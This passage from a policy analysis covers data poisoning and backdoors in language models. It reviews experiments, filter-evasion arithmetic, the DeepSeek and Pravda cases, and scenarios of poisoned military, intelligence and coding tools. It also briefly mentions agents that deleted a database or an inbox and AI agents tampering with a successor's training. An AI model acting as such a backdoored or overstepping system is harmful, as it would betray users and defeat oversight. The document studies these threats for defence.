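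Other studies disagree on whether larger models are harder to poison. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023) reports that larger Llama models were harder to attack during fine-tuning, with the 13- and 30-billion-parameter versions needing at least 5 and 10 per cent poison respectively to match the attack's results on the 7-billion one. But Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, found that attacks succeeded far more often on larger models. They trained three models on the same 100 billion tokens with 0.1 per cent poison. After post-training, their main attack worked on 13 per cent of test prompts for the 0.6-billion-parameter model, 52 per cent at 1.7 billion and 93 per cent at 4 billion.

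Graf and colleagues planted a bias instead of a backdoor, making models favour one company over a rival. Before fine-tuning, model size made little difference to the effect. After fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40 per cent of it, while one ten times larger kept less than 15 per cent. Whether larger models are more vulnerable therefore seems to depend on the behaviour, the model family and later training. The claim that the number of poisoned documents needed stays constant as models grow has firmer support, at least for simple behaviours in models of up to 13 billion parameters.

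### What a filter would have to catch

Developers already discard much of what they collect from the web, and a filter aimed at poison could remove most planted documents. Banerjee and Aarne calculate how good such a filter would have to be for a model with 5 trillion parameters, close to some public estimates of GPT-4.5's size. At 20 tokens per parameter, the model would train on 100 trillion tokens. They assume 250 documents of 1,150 tokens each are enough to create a backdoor. If a filter catches a fraction $c$ of the poison, the attacker has to plant $250/(1-c)$ documents for 250 to get through.

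| Poison caught | Documents to plant | Tokens | Share of 100 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 250 | 287,500 | 0.0000003% |
| 99% | 25,000 | 28.75 million | 0.000029% |
| 99.9% | 250,000 | 287.5 million | 0.00029% |

Even against the better filter, the attacker needs less than 1/300,000 of the corpus. Banerjee and Aarne conclude that filters would have to be extraordinarily accurate.

The calculation's boldest assumption is that 250 documents would still be enough for a model nearly 400 times larger than any in the experiment. It also assumes that every planted document is equally likely to get past a filter, whereas a filter may well catch or miss thousands of similar documents together. The figure of 1,150 tokens is too low, since Souly and colleagues give an average of 1,680. Correcting it raises the token counts by almost half but leaves the number of documents unchanged.

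Banerjee and Aarne also assume that the filter never discards clean text, though they acknowledge that real filters discard a lot of it. Suppose the 99.9 per cent filter wrongly removed one clean document in a thousand. It would discard about 100 billion tokens of clean text along with 287 million tokens of poison. Anyone checking the discarded text by hand would find that more than 99.7 per cent of it was clean. A stricter filter would catch more poison but leave the developer with a less capable model.

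The table can also be read in the defender's favour, because a filter that catches 99 per cent of the poison forces the attacker to plant a hundred times as much. Ordinary data cleaning makes the attack harder still. Graf and colleagues simulated adding text to other people's web pages and followed it through the steps that turn a web crawl into a training dataset. About 3.4 per cent of the pages allowed such additions, 71.9 per cent of the planted text survived conversion to plain text, and 5.5 per cent of that passed the usual quality filters. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of about 0.13 per cent.

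To get 250 documents into the dataset at that rate, an attacker would have to try to poison about 190,000 pages. Graf and colleagues think automated tools could do this. If a separate filter then caught 99 per cent of the remaining poisoned documents, the attacker would need about 19 million pages, or about 190 million if it caught 99.9 per cent. Attacks that large would be much harder to hide, though these figures assume that the filters work independently of one another.

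Both calculations depend on the filter recognising the poison. According to Banerjee and Aarne, some newer poisoned datasets have passed filters built to catch them. A developer could not count on a catch rate near 99 per cent against those datasets.

### Harmful behaviour, later training and larger models

Making a model write gibberish is a poor proxy for the attacks a spy or criminal would want. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that a model that doesn't respond at all is fairly easy to detect, while one that has become less capable is harder. Anthropic notes that earlier researchers had found it harder to plant insecure code or disable safety rules than to produce gibberish. Gibberish may also be easier to remove. Some developers have another model rewrite web text before training, and Graf and colleagues found that rewriting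 destroyed the gibberish poison but preserved about two-thirds of planted false claims.

Hu and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2025 experiment, tested a far more dangerous behaviour. Their models operated a computer by typing commands, and the backdoor made them run an attacker's program on the user's machine. Their largest model's 93 per cent success rate is for this attack. A prompt counts as a success if the model ran the program in at least one of 32 attempts, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower. Models of the same size that they trained with a different kind of trigger ran it on only 10.5 per cent of prompts.

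The 0.1 per cent of poison used to get these results amounted to about 500,000 documents, far more than 250. When Hu and colleagues cut the number to 2,500, using the weaker trigger, the attack worked on 1.4 per cent of prompts in a single training run. They did not test so few documents with the stronger trigger. They also used the same amount of training text throughout, so they could not check whether the number of documents needed to produce harmful behaviours stays constant as datasets grow. A government deciding how urgently to fund defences would want to know this, because planting half a million documents is much harder than planting 250.

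It was unclear in 2025 whether a backdoor planted in pre-training would survive what developers do to a model afterwards. Souly and colleagues found that further training on clean text slowly weakened their backdoor. In a small test, they trained the German-switching models to answer German questions in English. This cut the attack success rate almost to zero in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, and 100 such examples brought it below 30 per cent in GPT-3.5 Turbo. But a real developer would not know which behaviour to train against, as the researchers did.

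Hu and colleagues put their models through three stages of clean post-training, including training on safety and on computer tasks. At the 0.1 per cent dose, the main backdoor in the largest model survived almost unchanged, working on 92.0 per cent of prompts after the first stage and 92.7 per cent after the last. Developers therefore can't rely on ordinary post-training to remove backdoors. Many companies now also train on high-quality data between pre-training and post-training, and nobody knows how that affects backdoors.

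The remaining gap is model size. Models with 13 billion parameters are small by current standards, and the 2026 studies used even smaller ones, with up to 4 billion parameters in Hu and colleagues' study and 1.3 billion in Graf and colleagues'. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) treats the 250-document result as making attacks on training data more plausible, but not as proof that so few documents could teach one of today's largest models to steal data. Only a few companies could afford to run the experiment at full scale, so a public institute would need their cooperation.

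### Whether to publish

Attackers can learn what works from research like this. Souly and colleagues accept that their paper could encourage people to try poisoning. They answer that the attacks were already in the literature, that they released no code or data, and that they had not shown a backdoor surviving realistic post-training. They also argue that publication helps defenders more than attackers, because an attacker has to commit to the poisoned documents first, and the defender can then inspect both the dataset and the finished model with new methods. The AI Security Institute's *Examining backdoor data poisoning at scale* similarly says the release was meant to "spur others to take defensive action".

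The argument about who moves first holds only if defenders have a working method and use it. Even then, they can do little for people who have already downloaded a poisoned open-weight model, because the developer cannot recall their copies.

In January 2026 Futurism reported on Poison Fountain, a project that supplies website owners with faulty code for AI companies' crawlers to collect. Its organisers, some of whom reportedly work for large American AI companies, say they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". According to Red Hot Cyber, a security news site, they based the idea largely on the October 2025 research. That research doesn't support their plan very well. It showed that a few hundred documents can teach a model one response to one rare phrase, but the organisers want to make models worse in general. For that, the clean code in a dataset would still outweigh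 the bad. Futurism doubted whether many sites would join, and whether companies would have trouble removing the material.

Some of the 2025 paper's reassurances do not apply to newer work. Hu and colleagues demonstrated a harmful backdoor that survives post-training and published their code. Outside researchers can now test defences against a realistic attack, which they could not do with the 2025 paper alone, but attackers can study the same code.

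## Poisoning seen outside the laboratory

In the 250-document experiment, researchers poisoned models they had trained themselves. Opponents of public spending on defences can fairly ask how often outsiders have poisoned a model in public use, and whether the threat is mostly hypothetical. Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, calls poisoning "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability" and offers four cases.

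Two of Hershkovitz's four cases are weak evidence of attacks on working systems. One is a 2018 research study that used data on warfarin, a blood-thinning drug. The other dates from 2023, when Carlini and colleagues worked out how an attacker could poison sources such as Wikipedia and a large image dataset. The third case is real but crude. It involves Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from its conversations. In 2016 users got it to produce racist abuse and Holocaust denial, according to The Stack, a technology news site. The damage was obvious, and Tay was short-lived. The fourth case is a Russian network of websites called Pravda.

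Quieter attacks are harder to prove because an investigator has to show that somebody planted the material on purpose, that the developer trained on it, and that the training changed the model's answers. Investigators have not shown all three in either of the two best-known recent cases, Pravda and an episode involving the Chinese company DeepSeek.

### DeepSeek R1 and Pliny the Liberator

Pliny the Liberator is the pseudonym of a researcher who publishes jailbreaks, instructions that get chatbots to break their safety rules. Pliny kept jailbreaks for more than 25 models in a public code repository. In early 2025, a short request that mentioned Pliny made DeepSeek's R1 model drop its safety rules. In *Poison in the Pipeline*, Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) report that the request worked without a live internet connection. They infer that DeepSeek had trained the model on Pliny's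 repository.

If the model was offline, it can't have been looking the jailbreaks up, so it must have learned something about Pliny in training. But it could have learned this from the many social media posts about Pliny's exploits rather than from the repository. The request might also have worked with an invented name in place of Pliny's. Figueroa and Pliny don't report testing this or say how often the request succeeded. They also couldn't search DeepSeek's training data, which the company has not published.

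In their account, the evidence under the heading "Confirmation" is a social media post by Figueroa, and they quote nothing from DeepSeek. Banerjee and Aarne cite only this account when they write that Pliny "successfully backdoored" R1. A more cautious description is that R1's response to Pliny's name suggests its training data included Pliny's material or writing about it.

In a similar episode, Pliny got Qwen 2.5-Max, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, to produce obscene song lyrics. Some observers blamed poisoned training data, but Pliny said the model's search tool had fetched text planted on the web months earlier. Vitaly Simonovich of the security company Cato Networks told The Stack that he would call this indirect prompt injection, but that the same text could become poison if a model trained on it. To a user, the Qwen and DeepSeek episodes would have looked much the same.

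Even if the inference about R1 is right, the episode was mild, because the people who typed the request wanted the model to break its rules. A spy or criminal would need a trigger that appeared in other people's ordinary work. Still, a lone researcher with no access to DeepSeek may have influenced its model just by publishing text.

### The Pravda network

Pravda (the Russian word for "truth") is a network of websites that republish material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers. It dates from April 2022, and Viginum, the French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, first identified it in February 2024. Viginum found that a company in Russian-occupied Crimea administered the network. Pravda published about 3.6 million articles in 2024 but had very few readers. One of its main English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project,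 a US non-profit, concluded that the articles were probably intended for AI models, and called the tactic "LLM (large language model) grooming".

Some of the evidence for that aim comes from John Mark Dougan, an American propagandist living in Moscow. In January 2025 he told a meeting there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". However, Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, note that Kremlin campaigns often exaggerate their influence to justify their budgets.

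Alarm about Pravda spread with an audit by NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, titled *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard's analysts put 15 false claims from the network to ten leading chatbots, using three styles of prompt for each claim. Of the 450 answers, 33.55 per cent repeated the claim, 48.22 per cent refuted it, and the rest did neither. Fifty-six answers linked to Pravda stories that made false claims.

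A third of the prompts behind the 33 per cent figure were written as if by a "malign actor" trying to produce misinformation, and an answer could count as repeating a claim even if it urged caution. Chatbots also repeat false claims that have nothing to do with Pravda. When NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) tested 11 chatbots on ten false claims about topics in the news, they repeated more than 28 per cent. The two rates aren't strictly comparable, because the chatbots and claims differed, but they are close.

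Alyukov and colleagues found a much lower rate in April 2025. They put 13 prompts to four chatbots from Manchester and Bern, repeating each prompt four times in each city. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5 per cent) supported the false claim. The chatbots cited Pravda sites in 34 answers, but only four of those used the links to support a falsehood.

Larger and more varied audits followed in 2026. The British think tank Demos examined 3,000 answers from five models about claims made by the Foundation to Battle Injustice, a Russian organisation under European Union sanctions. According to InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), a Ukrainian news report, about one answer in six supported the claims and 52 per cent refuted them. The remaining 31 per cent used the foundation's narratives without attributing them.

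The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports the highest rate. The Index chose topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly cover. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false claims in about 70 per cent of 128 answers, though many of these answers carried a warning or named the source. Claude presented the claim as true in about 20 per cent of all its answers, and Mistral in about 34 per cent.

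The largest study, Greene and Shapiro's *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (2026), found evidence to the contrary. It used an automated system to put 6,000 questions to five models and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers agreed with Kremlin narratives, even when the questions were about those narratives, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine.

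| Audit | Answers | Repeated or supported the claim | What the questions covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | 450 | 33.55% | 15 false claims from Pravda |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 | 5% | Kremlin claims, some obscure |
| Demos, July 2026 | 3,000 | About 17% | Claims by one sanctioned organisation |
| GDI, October 2026 | 256 | About 70%, often with a warning | Claims with little or no mainstream coverage |
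| Greene and Shapiro, 2026 | Nearly 90,000 | Under 10% | Kremlin narratives and news about Ukraine |

Much of the spread in reported rates comes from the choice of questions. Auditors will get a much higher rate if they ask about a village that only Russian state media have mentioned than if they ask what people usually ask about the war. Small samples also make the rates less certain. In May 2026, *Claude's Foreign-Influence Problem* (Marchl, Chomnalez and Blachez, 2026) reported that Claude had repeated pro-Kremlin falsehoods in response to 3 of 20 typical user prompts, and treated this as a sign that Claude was becoming more vulnerable. With only 20 prompts, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 38 per cent.

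### Web search or training?

None of these rates measures poisoned training data directly, because most of the chatbots can search the web while composing an answer. A chatbot that finds a Pravda article this way may have learned nothing from Pravda in training. The company can block the site the same day, but removing something a model learned in training may require retraining it.

Most of the evidence suggests that chatbots picked up Pravda stories through search rather than training. Their links to the stories suggest they were fetching pages, and NewsGuard itself attributes much of the network's success to techniques for rising in search results. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. The change can't have been complete, since nearly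 all the Pravda citations that Alyukov and colleagues found in April came from Copilot. GDI asked Mistral eight times about a Russian claim from July 2026 to have captured a village called Volnoye, and Mistral gave four different kinds of answer, ranging from flat agreement to saying there was no evidence. A belief fixed in training would probably have produced more consistent answers.

Alyukov and colleagues attribute the citations to "data voids", topics on which reliable sources have published little or nothing. In their audit, chatbots cited Pravda almost only when asked narrow questions that closely matched its stories. They argue that successful grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of questions. That doesn't follow, because planted material works best where nothing contradicts it, whether a model finds it by searching or learns it in training. Alyukov and colleagues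 also acknowledge that someone can create a data void deliberately, by inventing a story that reputable outlets have no reason to cover. Their evidence counts strongly against a general pro-Kremlin slant in the chatbots, but much less against poisoning on obscure subjects.

Blocking known sites may not be enough even when search is the cause. When GDI gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude, the number of answers that drew on them fell from 30 of 34 to one, but the number that agreed with the false claim hardly changed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), perhaps because other pages carried the same stories.

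The best evidence on training comes from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab, whose *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports on a search of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for pre-training. In November 2024 the archive held 37 articles from Pravda's English-language site, and a year later it held about 40,000. If those pages passed a developer's filters at the 5.5 per cent rate that Graf and colleagues measured for pages with planted comments, about 2,200 would remain. That is well over the 250 documents from which models learned to respond to a phrase. But no other text contradicted those 250 documents, whereas many of Pravda's stories concern a war that thousands of journalists cover.

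DFRLab also tested whether a large open-weight model, Llama 3.1 405B, had memorised propaganda, by giving it the first sentence of a known article and checking whether it could continue. The model reproduced almost word for word an article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine. It could not reproduce articles from Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of that operation's sites. A model therefore doesn't necessarily learn a text because it is in Common Crawl.

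DFRLab concludes that "LLM training data has already been compromised". It has good evidence that the model was trained on the RT article, but RT writes for human readers, and a model that can recite an article won't necessarily present its claims as true when answering a question. The Pravda network probably intends to influence AI, but its effect is unknown because Llama's training data ends in December 2023, before the network published most of its articles, and DFRLab had no suitable newer model to test.

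Some developers are acting without waiting for proof. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose makers removed the Pravda network and other sanctioned sites from its training data. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered out Russian state propaganda in this way. Larger companies may do the same without announcing it.

### Few attacks or few discoveries?

The public record, then, contains one crude attack on a chatbot in 2016, a plausible but unconfirmed case involving DeepSeek, and a propaganda network that affects search results and may affect training. It doesn't contain a confirmed case of a hidden backdoor that harmed the users of a commercial language model. This could mean that such attacks are rare or that people seldom discover them. How much the silence tells us depends on how likely each attack is to come to light. If that chance is $d$, and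 attacks come to light independently of one another, the probability that all of $N$ attacks stay hidden is

$$(1-d)^N$$

If half of all attacks were discovered, five attacks would all go undiscovered about 3 per cent of the time, so a lack of known cases would be good evidence that there had been very few attacks. If only 1 per cent were discovered, even a hundred attacks would all go undiscovered about 37 per cent of the time.

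For attacks that visibly ruin a model, as with Tay, $d$ is high, so the lack of recent reports suggests that successful ones are rare. For backdoors, $d$ is probably low, because ordinary accuracy tests don't reveal them. But poor detection is not evidence that backdoors exist, and treating the lack of cases as a sign of skilful attackers makes it impossible to disprove the claim that they do.

There are also reasons to expect that few attacks have happened so far. Figueroa and Pliny cite an estimate that planted text takes about six months to show up in a new model, and an outsider can't be sure it will get past the filters. A propagandist who plants a page for chatbots to find by searching can see results much sooner. Alyukov and colleagues add that hostile groups mostly use AI for routine tasks such as translating and writing phishing messages. A group that can get what it wants this way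 has little need to poison a model. An intelligence service that is willing to wait might still want to plant a backdoor.

The objection is therefore strong against claims that poisoning is a proven and widespread crime, but weaker against research on detection, because nobody can find out whether the objection is right without better detection. The known cases can't provide a real figure to replace the invented 2 per cent in the earlier example of six companies.

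### Records that would settle the question

Asking companies whether they have experienced a poisoning attack gives only a partial answer, because a company that has never looked for a backdoor can truthfully say it has found none. A useful survey would also cover what each company had checked and how.

The most useful record for investigating a suspected case is the data's provenance, meaning where it came from, when the developer collected it and what has happened to it since. With that record, DeepSeek could search its training data for Pliny's text and see whether the text got through the filters. It could then train a small model with and without the text to test whether the text made any difference. If a chatbot uses the web, the company would also need to log which pages the system read before each answer. The links in an answer are not enough, because GDI found that Claude sometimes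 searched without citing anything. Outside auditors could ask a chatbot the same questions with its search tool on and off.

To estimate how common backdoors are, investigators would need to count the models they found clean as well as the poisoned ones, and to know how often their methods miss a backdoor. Banerjee and Aarne propose exercises in which private security companies try to poison leading models, which could measure that miss rate. In a hypothetical exercise, a detection method finds 8 of 20 planted backdoors, or 40 per cent. If investigators then use it to check 50 commercial models chosen at random and find no backdoors, they can say with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than about 15 per cent of commercial models have them. If they check 500 and find none, the limit falls to about 1.5 per cent. Both limits would be higher if real attackers hid their backdoors better than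 the companies did in the exercise.

Public incident databases can't provide these figures. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, lists the Pravda network as "allegedly" seeding models with disinformation. An entry records that someone has raised a concern, but not how many models anyone checked.

Banerjee and Aarne want the Department of Homeland Security to set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC) for leading developers and national security agencies. The centre could help with suspected cases of poisoning. A company that found a suspicious set of documents could warn the others, which could search their own data for it. Firms that would never announce such a discovery might report it in confidence. Finding the same material at several firms would be much better evidence of a campaign than one odd answer from a chatbot.

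The centre's proposed membership is a weakness, though, because it would include only the leading American companies. DFRLab expects smaller developers and those who release open-weight models to be the most exposed, because they rely more on public data and tend to filter it less strictly. The centre would miss many of them, and it would have learned nothing from DeepSeek. Confidentiality is also a problem, because taxpayers can't judge the threat from reports they never see. Each year, the centre could publish the total number of models and datasets its members had checked, the methods they had used, and the numbers of suspected and confirmed cases, without naming companies.

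## Poisoned AI in defence, intelligence and government software

The national security argument for research on poisoning is based on how much damage a poisoned model could do when soldiers, intelligence analysts or government programmers rely on it, and on a hostile state's reasons for planting one, rather than on past cases.

### Sabotage, subversion and the likely attackers

Banerjee and Aarne divide attacks on a model's integrity into sabotage, which makes the model worse at its job or more expensive to run, and subversion, which makes it serve the attacker through political bias, a backdoor or a secret loyalty. Sabotage is usually easier to detect. Banerjee and Aarne think it is unlikely for now because AI is not yet central to developing weapons, but they expect states to consider it once that changes. As precedents, they cite Stuxnet, a computer worm that hit Iran's nuclear programme,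 and Triton, malware aimed at industrial control systems.

They also judge who is likely to attack:

| Attacker | Likelihood | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| States | Highest | Strong motives, large budgets and a record of sabotage, though discovery would carry diplomatic costs |
| Insiders | Moderate | Legitimate access and knowledge of gaps in monitoring, but a risk of prison |
| Terrorist groups | Moderate, with less chance of success than a state | Strong motives, but little money or skill beyond crude poisoning of public data |
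| AI agents with goals their developers did not intend | Low today, possibly higher soon | An agent could tamper with the training of its successor, but probably lacks the ability so far |
| Criminals | Not a leading threat | Ransomware and theft pay better |

The ranking is a judgement, because too few attacks are known to base it on counts. The groups overlap, since a state can recruit an insider. Among insiders, Banerjee and Aarne worry especially about senior executives, who can often override security controls. Pliny the Liberator, the researcher behind the most plausible outside case so far, belongs to none of the five groups.

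Hershkovitz includes criminals and business competitors among the plausible attackers, because planting material where future models will collect it can be easier than breaking into a protected system. Criminals might therefore be able to do it, but Banerjee and Aarne object that they would gain little. Even someone who poisoned the models that investment funds consult would have to predict how far the bad advice would move prices, and when.

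There is some evidence that states and insiders already target AI companies. Crovitz, Salvador and Mahmood give two examples in *Accelerating AI Agent Adoption Through Improved Security*, published in May 2026 by the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration. An American court convicted a former Google engineer of taking AI technology to China, and OpenAI reported that a Chinese espionage group had tried to get into the company through phishing. Neither case involved altering a model, but someone with enough access to copy a company's secrets might also be able to change its training data.

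### A soldier with a patch

IARPA's *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders* (2024) gives the example of a classifier that separates possible soldiers from civilians by detecting combat clothing. An attacker trains it to label anyone wearing a military patch as a civilian.

To do this, the attacker has to get falsely labelled pictures into the training set or supply a model that contains the backdoor. The backdoor has to survive any further training, and the attacker's troops have to wear the patch. IARPA adds that a trigger must be rare in normal use, or people will notice the classifier going wrong. Taken literally, the example fails this condition, because many soldiers wear patches and an ordinary test on pictures of soldiers would expose the fault. A careful attacker would choose one unusual design and keep it hidden until it was needed.

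The military could test the classifier on a wide range of insignia, or compare its answers with those of a second sensor or a model from another supplier. If operators review only the people whom the classifier labels as soldiers, they will miss any soldiers it labels as civilians. Requiring a person to approve every strike therefore protects civilians from a mistaken attack, but it doesn't protect troops from enemies the classifier has missed. To catch those errors, operators would also have to check a sample of the people labelled as civilians.

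The least proven steps are getting poisoned images into a military training set and making the patch work in the field. Military images are harder for an outsider to access than public ones. Gu and colleagues fooled their model with a sticker on one real stop sign, but a patch on a moving person would look much smaller and less steady from a drone.

An enemy could also fool a trained model, which may be easier than poisoning its training data. A former leader of the CIA's digital transformation, writing in The Cipher Brief, imagines vehicles with a pattern that makes a drone mistake them for civilian infrastructure. This is an adversarial example, so even a perfect defence against poisoning would not stop it. More systems are likely to become open to both attacks. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon has asked Congress for $53.6 billion for autonomy, drone platforms and supplying forces under attack,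 DefenseScoop (2026) reports, although much of that money would buy things other than AI.

### An analyst's tool that underrates an adversary

Banerjee and Aarne also warn that intelligence analysts might come to rely on a system that consistently underestimates an adversary. This attack needs no trigger, but it would have to bias the model's judgement in one direction on one subject without causing errors large enough for analysts to notice.

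This kind of bias is harder to detect than the political kind. An evaluator can recognise a slanted answer about Chinese politics, but may be unable to check an estimate of an adversary's missile stocks because only the adversary may know the true number. In a hypothetical case, a tool's estimates are normally wrong by about 20 per cent in either direction, and poisoning makes them 10 per cent too low on average. The agency would need to learn the true answers for about 16 independent estimates before it could distinguish the bias from ordinary error, which could take years. Hershkovitz also describes dormant poisoning, which stays inactive until a crisis or some other set condition, so checking the tool's earlier estimates would not reveal it.

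Analysts' main protection today is that they have other sources. They can also give the same evidence to models from different developers, or swap the country's name and see whether the estimate changes. Hershkovitz points out that such checks are limited because analysts and AI models both learn from Wikipedia, scientific papers and public datasets. If someone has corrupted those sources, an analyst and a model may agree because they share the same mistake. Hershkovitz recommends exercises that test how analysts behave when an AI system's answers are plausible but unreliable.

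The poisoning itself is the least proven step. The bias that Graf and colleagues planted mostly faded during fine-tuning. None of the experiments described so far tested whether poisoning could distort how a model judges the evidence it is given, as an analyst's tool would have to do. An attacker might do better to plant false reports for the tool to read while it works, which would not require changing the training data.

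### A coding assistant that weakens government software

In Banerjee and Aarne's scenario, set in 2028, Chinese intelligence officers steal login details from engineers at an AI company and study its data filters. They then fill public code repositories with examples that will pass those filters, and the company trains its next coding assistant on them. The assistant writes normal code until it recognises signs of American software, such as naming styles that only federal contractors use. It then adds small errors of the kind programmers make by accident, such as flaws in login checks or memory handling.

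Banerjee and Aarne suggest two other triggers, in case this one goes off too often during the company's own tests. The assistant could wait for a secret passphrase that Chinese agents inside the target organisation would slip into its files, or it could require two signals at once, such as American code and the name of a particular agency. The passphrase makes the attack much less efficient, because it needs an agent inside every target. Such an agent could plant a flaw directly, though a meaningless string of characters would be easier to explain if someone found it.

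Access controls and tamper-proof logs at the AI company might stop the attack early. If they fail, government programmers could still catch the flaws through code review, automated testing or a second company's model, but it would be much harder to discover that the assistant was poisoned. Suppose it normally leaves 20 exploitable flaws in every 10,000 pieces of code, and the backdoor raises this to 24 in government software. Even if reviewers found every flaw, they would have to check about 110,000 pieces of government code, and as many from elsewhere, before the difference clearly exceeded chance. If they found only half the flaws, they would need about 220,000 of each.

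But reviewers don't need to know about the backdoor to repair the code. If they catch 90 per cent of all flaws, and the planted ones are no harder to find, they will remove 90 per cent of those too. There is also a tension in Banerjee and Aarne's scenario between keeping the rate of flaws within the normal range and having the poisoned code open up banks and military systems across the country. If software already contains 20 accidental flaws for every four planted ones, the attackers gain fairly little from the extra flaws, and their main advantage would be knowing what kind of mistake to look for.

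The least proven step is teaching a large model to recognise a type of customer and respond with varied, subtle errors. Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived post-training, but it only made small models run one particular program. Bowen and colleagues used the year as a trigger for insecure code, a much plainer signal than the writing habits of federal contractors.

### How much the government uses AI

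Banerjee and Aarne's figure of 64 per cent includes federal employees who use AI only several times a week, though their summary says that over 60 per cent use it daily. The survey behind it, EY (2024), has the same inconsistency, because its text refers to "near-daily" use but a chart labels the answer "daily". The sample is a larger problem. Only 90 federal employees took part, all in senior grades. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, and EY recruited its respondents through a survey panel.

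Other surveys found much less use. In Eagle Hill Consulting's *61 percent of government employees haven’t used artificial intelligence at work* (2024), only 8 per cent of employees used generative AI every day. That survey covered state and local as well as federal employees and left out other kinds of AI, so it doesn't refute EY's figure, but it shows that the figure is a poor guide to the whole workforce.

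Newer military figures are stronger evidence. The Defense Department opened GenAI.mil, a platform for commercial AI models, in December 2025. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* (Harper, 2026) quotes an official who said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used the platform by September 2026, and that about half a million were using generative AI nearly every day. About 80,000 people in the department used such tools when the second Trump administration began. *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure a day later, so the officials may have been counting different things. The department also plans to put leading models on its secret and top-secret networks.

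The contract figures have grown even faster:

| Year | Defense Department AI contracts | Potential value |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 254 | $269 million |
| 2024 (data to August 2023) | 657 | $4.3 billion |
| 2026 | 1,319 | $90.7 billion |

The number of contracts for 2026 comes from Brookings, a Washington research institute, and their value from IBM's *Federal AI Spending in 2026*. Potential value is the most the government could spend if it used every contract in full. *Federal AI Adoption in 2026*, a summary of the same research by the software company BP3, puts the total across all agencies at $91.8 billion in 2026, of which the government had committed only $7.2 billion, or about 8 per cent. IBM also reports that the potential value of the Defense Department's contracts has risen by 1,605 per cent since 2024, but an increase from $4.3 billion to $90.7 billion is about 2,000 per cent.

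Civilian agencies spend far less but use AI widely. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that the official inventory for 2025 lists 3,611 uses, of which 1,818 had reached at least the pilot stage. Contractors were involved in 72 per cent of the fully deployed systems for which agencies gave details, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Agencies therefore often depend on training data that somebody else chose. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, notes a concern that suppliers may be training their models on flawed data.

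### Would better security speed up adoption?

Crovitz and colleagues want the government to adopt AI agents more quickly. They argue that fear of poisoning, hijacking and unpredictable behaviour is holding it back, and quote NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which said that security concerns about agents "hinder adoption today". On this view, faster adoption would justify research that makes agents safer, even if no spy ever attacks them. They propose spending about $50 million a year, through DARPA and the National Science Foundation, on research into how models work internally, how to control agents and how to make models harder to attack.

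The argument may appeal to officials who would otherwise think security slows AI down, but there is little evidence that poisoning is delaying the military's use of agents. Crovitz and colleagues base that claim on a television interview in which Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, named poisoning as a concern. Meanwhile, use of generative AI in his department grew about twentyfold without a reliable test for backdoors. Chatbots carry less risk than agents, but Harper reports that staff had also created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil.

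Studies of what slows agencies down mostly identify other obstacles. Brookings interviewed federal technologists and blames shortages of skilled staff, a risk-averse culture, purchasing and funding problems, and low public trust. In EY's 2024 survey, 48 per cent of respondents named unclear rules on governance and ethics, the most common barrier. MeriTalk reports that a 2026 EY survey found agencies stuck with old technology and workforce gaps. Worries about security could be part of the risk-averse culture Brookings describes, but none of these studies singles out poisoning.

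Crovitz and colleagues' examples of harm include risks other than poisoning. One AI agent deleted a company's live database and another began deleting its user's inbox, though nobody had poisoned either. In a third case, researchers showed that an email could hijack Microsoft's Copilot assistant and make it leak private data. Work on hijacking and reliability might speed adoption without any funding for poisoning research. Research on poisoning could even slow adoption if a better test found backdoors or showed that nobody could rule them out.

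### From danger to a research budget

A poisoned model could do serious harm if used in a weapon or by an intelligence agency. That risk alone doesn't justify government funding for research on poisoning, because other precautions may reduce the harm more cheaply.

Limiting an agent's permissions works well when the harm comes from the agent's actions. An agent that can't open secret files or connect to the internet can't send them to a spy, whatever its training data contained. The same limits would do little about the classifier or the analyst's tool, which cause harm just by giving a wrong answer. They also wouldn't stop a coding assistant from writing a flaw into code that a person later approves.

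Human review covers more cases, but Crovitz and colleagues warn that it is slow and expensive, and that tired or hurried reviewers tend to accept the machine's output. They suggest using a small, trusted model to monitor a larger one and refer suspicious actions to a person. This would also need research, since Banerjee and Aarne consider such control methods the least developed of the defences they examine. That research would be useful beyond poisoning, because a monitor can also block harmful actions caused by hijacking or a malfunction.

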